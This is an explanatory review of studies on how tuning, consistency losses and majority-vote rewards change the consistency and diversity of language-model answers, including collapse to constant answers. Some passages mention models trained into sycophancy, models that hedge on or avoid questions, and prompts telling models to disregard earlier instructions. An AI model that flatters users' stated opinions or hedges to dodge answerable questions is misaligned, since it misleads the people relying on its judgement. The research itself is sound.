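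Moore and colleagues recorded answer probabilities, so every model could be rescored on its most likely answer alone. The base model's 60% and 40% would then count as a complete flip, just like the tuned model's 98.3% and 1.7%. If the base models lost their advantage, that would show that their flatter probabilities had produced it. Moore and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared models with people, who could only answer "yes" or "no", and the gap between models and people narrowed.

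A stricter check would use log-odds, because pure sharpening multiplies every log-odds by the same number. The base models should have high entropy on most questions, and the tuned models low entropy. Where a tuned model flips between two questions, its base model should lean slightly in opposite directions on them. The account would be wrong if the base models were confident as well as consistent, or if they leaned the same way on the questions where the tuned models flipped. In the latter case, tuning would have changed the direction of the model's lean as well as its strength.

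### What newer studies add

Liu and colleagues trained models themselves, so they knew which opinions the training data contained. From a US opinion survey, they selected questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then varied each group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100%. Their training sequences combined SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers.

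Training usually amplified the imbalance on the questions it covered. When 60% of the training answers were Democratic, Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT alone sided with Democrats on 72% of the questions where it matched either group. When it was instead trained with SFT on a balanced mix and then DPO on the 60% mix, it did so on 75%.

SFT amplified the imbalance even though it trains a model to imitate, partly because the score counts only the model's top answer. A model that had perfectly learned a 60:40 split on a question would still always have the majority's answer as its top choice. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, the amplification shrank, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear.

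Models trained on the balanced mixes mostly agreed with the two groups about equally, but they differed greatly in confidence, which Liu and colleagues measured from 0 (evenly spread answers) to 1 (certainty). After SFT alone, average confidence was below 0.25. Adding DPO raised it to about 0.7, and following DPO with GRPO raised it above 0.9. Entropy matters because, as with the averages in the Swedish study, the same apparent balance can come from indecision or from firm answers that cancel out.

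In another check, Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer texts but kept the numbers in place. In most cases, models trained on more of one group's answers then agreed with that group less. This makes it doubtful that the models had learned opinions at all. They had apparently learned which number to choose for a question, at least as much as which opinion to express.

Models that already had ordinary instruction tuning were also sensitive to format. Liu and colleagues tested three of them with five prompt templates, which varied the framing of the question, the labels or the order of the options. Switching templates changed a model's answer on 28% to 51% of the questions, depending on the model and the template. Reversing the options caused the most disagreement, between 47% and 51%. Random answers to a two-option question would disagree half the time. Since the base models couldn't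 follow the format, these figures don't show whether tuning increased or reduced the sensitivity.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared five model families before and after tuning and found that the tuned models were somewhat more consistent than the base models. They inferred each model's ranking of 301 values, such as honesty and privacy, from its choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They inferred a second ranking from longer answers, in which the model had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put the values it preferred first.

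The two rankings correlated only weakly. Tuning improved the match modestly overall, but very little for some models. Rankings from 10-argument and 20-argument answers agreed better with each other than with rankings from 5-argument answers. On survey questions about topics such as crime and health, tuning did not reliably improve agreement between answers of different lengths.

The apparent contradiction with Moore and colleagues can arise because a nearly indifferent model scores well on divergence but poorly on correlation. Its probabilities barely differ between questions, so it looks consistent on a divergence score. Its ranking of values is mostly noise, so a second ranking won't match the first and the correlation will be low. Sharpening can therefore improve a correlation and worsen a divergence score in the same model. The base models may also have had trouble arranging arguments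 by preference, which would have lowered their correlations for a reason unrelated to values.

### Asking for the whole distribution

A tuned model that keeps repeating one answer may still have information about the alternatives, as the coffee jokes in *Verbalized Sampling* showed. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to draw one outcome per call from a stated distribution, and repeated each request 200 times. When the numbers 1 to 5 should have been equally likely, the model gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. On five uneven distributions, it gave one answer in at least 98% of calls.

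Given a target of 70% A and 30% B, the model always answered A, but its answer moved to B when the researchers swapped the percentages, so it wasn't ignoring the request. Raising the sampling temperature couldn't produce the right mix either. On some targets, the odds on the top answer were more than a million to one, and reaching 70:30 would have taken a temperature of about 17, well above the maximum setting of 2.

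Jang and colleagues then asked the model to describe the whole distribution in a single call. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. The error was 0.03 when the model described the distribution and between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the prompt, when it was sampled repeatedly. But this was an easy test of knowledge, because the model only had to repeat the distribution stated in the prompt.

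A test on 100 public-opinion questions was harder because the prompts did not contain the answer. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, and its pooled answers were at a distance of 0.46 from the real survey. Its direct estimates of the public's answers were closer, at 0.22. The model evidently had information about public opinion that its individual answers did not reflect.

Asking a model to describe the range of opinions can reveal this knowledge because a single answer can then include more than one view. Suppose a model has learned that 55% of people support a policy and 45% oppose it, and tuning has sharpened its answers so much that it always gives the most likely one. If the question allows only "support" or "oppose", the model will answer "support" however many times the question is repeated. Its most likely answer can include both views if the question asks for percentages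 instead.

The percentages predict what other people would say and aren't evidence of a hidden moral view. A historian can describe how a country divided over slavery without sharing any of the opinions. Asking the model for percentages about its own verdicts wouldn't settle whether it has such a view, because these experiments show that a model's stated percentages can differ greatly from its behaviour. An evaluator would still have to change the facts of a case and see whether the verdict changes. Jang and colleagues tested artificial distributions and opinion surveys, not moral judgment.

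In the survey test, as in Huang's study, repeating a question was a poor way to measure stability. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repetitions for 57% of the combinations of persona and question. When the researchers changed the option order, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt, the answers varied more, and their distance from the real survey fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

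The comparison with base models used smaller open models and five artificial targets.

| Average distance from the target | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning amplifies a weakness that base models already have. The tuned models' collapse is real, since a model that always gave one of the likeliest options would have an average distance of 0.54 from these targets, exactly Qwen's score. But the base models may score better mostly because their answers are more evenly spread. A model that ignored the request and spread its answers evenly would average 0.18, slightly better than all three base models. The base models did use some of the instruction, since their distances on a 70:30 target were between 0.03 and 0.15, compared with 0.20 for an even spread. This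 is much weaker than a working ability to sample that tuning could have destroyed.

### What else changes between the two models

Comparing only the base model and the finished chatbot can't show which stage of training changed the answers, as with Llama 3.1's bias towards "no". Testing intermediate versions helps identify the stage. In the OLMo 2 family, Jang and colleagues found that the average distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Because each stage started from the previous one, these increases show when the collapse grew but not what each method would have done alone.

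They also added the weight changes from SFT in increasing amounts to the base model, using the same prompt throughout. The distance rose to 0.317 with the full change and to 0.410 with 1.25 times the change. This is good evidence that the increase came from the training rather than from a difference in prompts.

Models can also reach the same final behaviour through different training histories. Liu and colleagues took models that all sided with Democrats after two stages of training and told them to disregard earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Models that already leaned Democratic after the first stage switched on 14% of the questions, while those that were neutral at that point switched on 39%.

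A difference between a tuned model and its base model is harder to explain when the training data is undisclosed. Moore and colleagues couldn't examine the data behind their tuned models, so they couldn't say why those models' consistency varied more from topic to topic than the base models' did. A developer may have included many examples about women's rights and none about euthanasia, or may have written rules for both. In either case, sharpening would be only part of the explanation.

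Closed models such as GPT-4o have no public base model, so outside evaluators can't make this comparison. They can still compare the model's descriptions with its repeated answers, as Jang and colleagues did. An open model can serve as a rough stand-in, but the result may not apply to the closed model. Tuning raised the average distance by 0.15 in Llama and by 0.34 in Qwen, although the two base models had almost the same average distance.

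## Training for consistency without rewarding a constant answer

If rewording a question changes a model's answer, a developer can train the model to give all the variants the same answer. The simplest approach is to penalise every difference between the answers, but a model that gives every question the same answer is never penalised.

### A loss that a constant answer minimises

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) writes the general objective as

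L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a question, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the model's output or some part of its internal state, and d is the distance between the two results. Training lowers the average distance toward its minimum of zero. A model that answers "no" to everything reaches zero because its outputs always match, but so does a model that judges each question and is unaffected by how it is presented. The loss is the same for both because it doesn't include any comparison between answers to different questions.

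Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, encountered this problem when training MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about medical images. For one image, the model gave a strong "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but a weak "no" to "Is pleural fluid present?", although the two questions mean the same thing. When they trained it only to answer paraphrases consistently, it learned to say "yes" to every question, whatever the image showed, and its accuracy fell to chance.

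They fixed this by adding a second term:

L = L_consistency + λ × L_accuracy

The accuracy term is the negative log probability of the correct answer, summed over both wordings. A model that always says "yes" therefore incurs a large penalty whenever the correct answer is "no". On 158 questions about chest X-rays, the share of answers that flipped between paraphrases fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three questions. On a second dataset, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%, so the model had not become more consistent by giving a constant answer.

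### Doing without an answer key

Most value questions have no correct answer, so an accuracy term can't be used for them. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends pairing any consistency objective with an ordinary training objective, such as a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That penalty needs no labels, but it only protects what the reference model already does. If the reference model hedges on everything, the penalty preserves that hedging.

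Their framework also covers cases in which the answer should change. They write this requirement, called equivariance, as

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

where g changes the question and g′ is the matching change in the answer. In a flip pair, g swaps "approve" for "oppose" and g′ swaps "yes" for "no". When the moral facts change, a developer usually knows only the direction in which the answer should move, but that is enough for a training signal. In the nurse example, "permissible" should be less likely when she leaves a patient in danger than when the tea is late. A developer could penalise any shortfall in that gap:

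L = E[(p(x) − p(x′))²] + λ × E[max(0, m − (p(mild) − p(grave)))]

Here p is the probability that the model answers "permissible", x′ is a rewording of x, and m is the smallest acceptable gap between the mild and grave versions. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, the two imagined models that judged the nurse would score as follows.

| | Consistency term | Direction term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which responds to the harm | 0.00065 | 0 | 0.00065 |
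| Model B, which almost never says "permissible" | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5001 |

Model B has the lower loss on consistency alone, but adding the direction term reverses the ranking. This term requires agreement only on which version is worse, and it doesn't set the threshold the model should use.

This formula is illustrative and untested. A model could satisfy it by learning that alarming words mean "not permissible", so the training pairs should include alarming facts that favour the action, such as a fire in the neighbour's house. As in testing, competing moral theories should agree that the facts are relevant, or the loss would train the model towards one theory.

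### Ruling out "fifty-fifty"

Burns, Ye and colleagues encountered an early version of the problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to find out, without using labels, what a language model represents as true. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input and outputs the probability that a statement is true.

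For each yes-no question, they wrote one statement answering "Yes" and one answering "No". The two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to one, so they penalised any departure from that:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement has no loss at all. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term:

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The confidence term equals 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and zero only when at least one is zero. It would also fail by itself, since a probe could classify both statements as false. Together, the two terms push the probe to classify one statement as true and the other as false.

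The loss in contrast-consistent search is zero when a probe calls one statement in each "Yes"/"No" pair true and the other false with full confidence, regardless of which one it calls true. A probe that always calls the "Yes" statement true therefore has zero loss. Burns and colleagues blocked that solution by subtracting the average activation of the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement's activation, and doing the same for the "No" statements. Both groups then have the same average, so a linear probe can't put all of one group above its threshold and all of the other below it.

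Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any rule for sorting questions into two classes can achieve the best possible loss, even if the rule is unrelated to truth. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of those trained with the method of Burns and colleagues sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompts stated what a character called Alice thought of the review, the probes predicted her opinion.

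The method can still find something related to truth. In the original study, it averaged 71.2% accuracy on ordinary prompts, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. But the confidence and consistency terms didn't guarantee that result. On moral questions, a model could satisfy both terms by always adopting the user's stated opinion, and its answers would still vary from case to case. Pres and colleagues cite work in which consistency training amplified this kind of sycophancy in models built to study sycophancy.

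### Rewarding the majority vote

Reinforcement learning can produce the same collapse when developers use agreement as the reward. Developers without an answer key can sample several solutions to a problem and reward those whose final answer matches the most common one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on mathematics problems often rose at first and then fell sharply. Meanwhile, the number of distinct answers in each batch shrank until the model was giving the same answer to different problems.

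Their proof explains how this happens. Suppose "12" wins the vote on several problems by luck. Training makes "12" more likely on those problems, and also on others because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. "12" then wins more votes. Once every sample answers "12", all the samples earn the same reward. The algorithm learns only from differences in reward within a group, so the rewards can no longer move the model away from that answer. A KL penalty does little to prevent this because it is summed over tokens, and changing a short final answer adds much less to the penalty than changing a long chain of reasoning.

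Ye and colleagues' remedy, outcome-masked policy optimisation, still bases the reward on agreement but blocks updates to the tokens of the final answer. Training adjusts only the reasoning and the formatting around the answer, so the model can't raise its reward just by making "12" more likely at the end. Accuracy remained stable over ten passes through the training data, while accuracy under majority voting ended near zero. Training also stayed stable with a partial mask that gave answer tokens a quarter of the normal update, but it deteriorated gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

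| Average score on nine benchmarks | Majority vote | Outcome masking | Reward from true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9 | 31.2 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 43.9 |

The majority-vote scores come from the best checkpoint, so they leave out the later collapse. The masking scores also benefit from extra votes, which the model produces by comparing pairs of solutions.

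All of this work concerns reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and code, and the method may not work on value questions. Agreement among solutions to a maths problem is some evidence that the answer is right, but on a contested moral question it may only reflect the model's default. Masking might also leave the model a shortcut, because a paragraph about competing considerations fits almost any moral question and leads naturally to a hedge, whereas hardly any chain of reasoning fits every maths problem. Training could reinforce that paragraph and so make the hedge more likely, without ever updating the hedge itself. Ye and colleagues did not see the reasoning converge in this way, but they weren't testing questions that make it easy.

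### Restoring variety with Soft Preference Learning

Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose for the sharpening in preference tuning, splits the KL penalty into two parts. Training maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀)

H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers, and H(π, π₀) is their cross-entropy with the reference policy, which is low when the model gives answers that the reference policy finds likely. The weight α controls variety and β controls closeness to the reference. The best policy is then

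π(A) ∝ π₀(A)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives the usual objective. With α = 1 and a flat reference policy, the model's answers match the raters' split. The table applies the formula, with β = 0.1 and a flat reference policy, to the earlier example in which a change of wording shifts raters' preferences.

| Raters who prefer the answer, first wording → second | α = 0.1 (standard) | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
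|---|---|---|---|
| 80% → 70% | 99.9999% → 99.98% | 99.9% → 98.6% | 80% → 70% |
| 52% → 48% | 69% → 31% | 60% → 40% | 52% → 48% |

A larger α makes the framing effect smaller on the close question and easier to see on the lopsided one. An evaluator who tested only lopsided questions might conclude that the method had made the model less stable, when it had only exposed an effect already present among the raters.

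Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and compared it with raising the sampling temperature of a DPO model. They used three measures of diversity and three of quality, and Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off in all nine pairings. Varied attempts are useful on hard maths problems, and with 128 attempts per problem, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest problems in a grade-school maths set. Standard DPO did best on the easy and medium problems.

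Raising α increased variety but eventually lowered quality. The text rarely became gibberish, though, whereas it did at high sampling temperatures. The best results came from values between the standard setting and α = 1. One likely reason is that a large α preserves raters' mistakes along with their real disagreements. It also weakens the influence of the reference policy, whose exponent is only 0.1 at α = 1 and β = 0.1.

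More varied samples don't make a model sensitive to content. Suppose 80% of raters prefer "no" on every question. Standard tuning would produce a model that practically always says "no", and Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 would produce one that says "no" 80% of the time. Raw agreement between two wordings of a question would drop from about 1.00 to 0.68, but the content difference would be zero for both models. The method can preserve only the differences between cases that raters recognise.

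### What studies measure before and after training

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, tested models before and after fine-tuning them to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi scored each model under ten paraphrases of the instruction and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores. For the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, sensitivity fell from 0.0905 to 0.0265 with one training instruction and to 0.0299 with another. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.0126 to 0.0086 with one instruction and rose to 0.0189 with the other. Neither of these changes was statistically reliable, but the difference between the two training instructions was.

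A model that always gave the same answer would look perfectly consistent on this measure, because its score would be the same under every paraphrase. Choi includes no such baseline but does report average performance, which rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in the smallest model with the first instruction. A model that had stopped distinguishing between passages could not have improved its ranking like that. The measure can also miss inconsistency, because a model could change its answers on many individual items and still have the same overall score each time.

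Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measures variation across prompt templates on each item. Sadrieh trained four base models on 48 datasets, using several templates for each, and tested them on 11 unseen datasets. The measure counts only items that the model gets right under at least one template, because an item it gets wrong under every template has no variance and would make failure look like stability.

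This is a partial control for constant answers. On a balanced yes-no dataset whose templates all use the same answer words, a model that always says "yes" gets half the items right under every template. Those items pass the filter with zero variance, so the model still looks stable. Its constant answering would show up in Sadrieh's accuracy scores, which are reported alongside the variance.

The thesis also shows why a falling training loss is not enough. One method combined the usual loss for correct answers with a Jensen-Shannon penalty for differences between templates. It did best on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but had the highest variance of any method on both Qwen models. Sadrieh attributes the failure to the model's consistency not carrying over to new tasks.

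Different phrasings of the same example pushed 57% of one model's parameters in conflicting directions, so Sadrieh's own methods keep only the updates to each parameter that agree with the dominant direction. This roughly halved the variance on the two small models but somewhat reduced accuracy on one of them. It had no clear advantage on the larger models, which Sadrieh trained with small add-on modules. A model trained with one of these methods gave the same answer under every template on four of six hand-picked difficult items, including one that it always got wrong.

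*Beyond Compression* (2026) uses a consistency score that requires correct answers. A maths problem counts only if the model answers each of three paraphrases correctly at least once in 16 attempts. For Qwen3-4B, the share of problems that met this standard rose from 26% in the base model to 84% after the full training. A model that always gave the same answer would score close to zero, because few maths problems have the same answer. The score wouldn't work for yes-no questions, however, because a model guessing at random would almost always be right at least once in 16 attempts.

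### A test for any training method

A developer who trains a model to be consistent on value questions should run the same audit before and after training. Framing effects should fall, content effects should hold on cases the model has not seen, and the share of hedges and default answers should not rise. The results below are invented and assume a test set with equal numbers of cases that warrant "yes" and "no".

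| | Before training | Useful training | Collapse to "no" | More hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect on close cases, in points | 30 | 10 | No close cases found | 10 |
| Content effect among verdicts, in points | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Hedges and refusals | 10% | 10% | 0% | 45% |
| "No" answers | 45% | 45% | 100% | 28% |

If the evaluator excluded hedges and refusals, the last model would look as good as the one with useful training, even though it now avoids nearly half the questions. Some extra hedging may be justified on open cases, so the evaluator should count hedges separately on cases with an agreed verdict.

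The evaluator also has to search for close cases again after training, because saturation may hide the framing effect on the old ones. The unseen cases should involve new settings and new kinds of facts. A model trained on cases about nurses and patients might pass a test about doctors and patients by reacting to medical danger, but still ignore whether a landlord has told a tenant about a gas leak.
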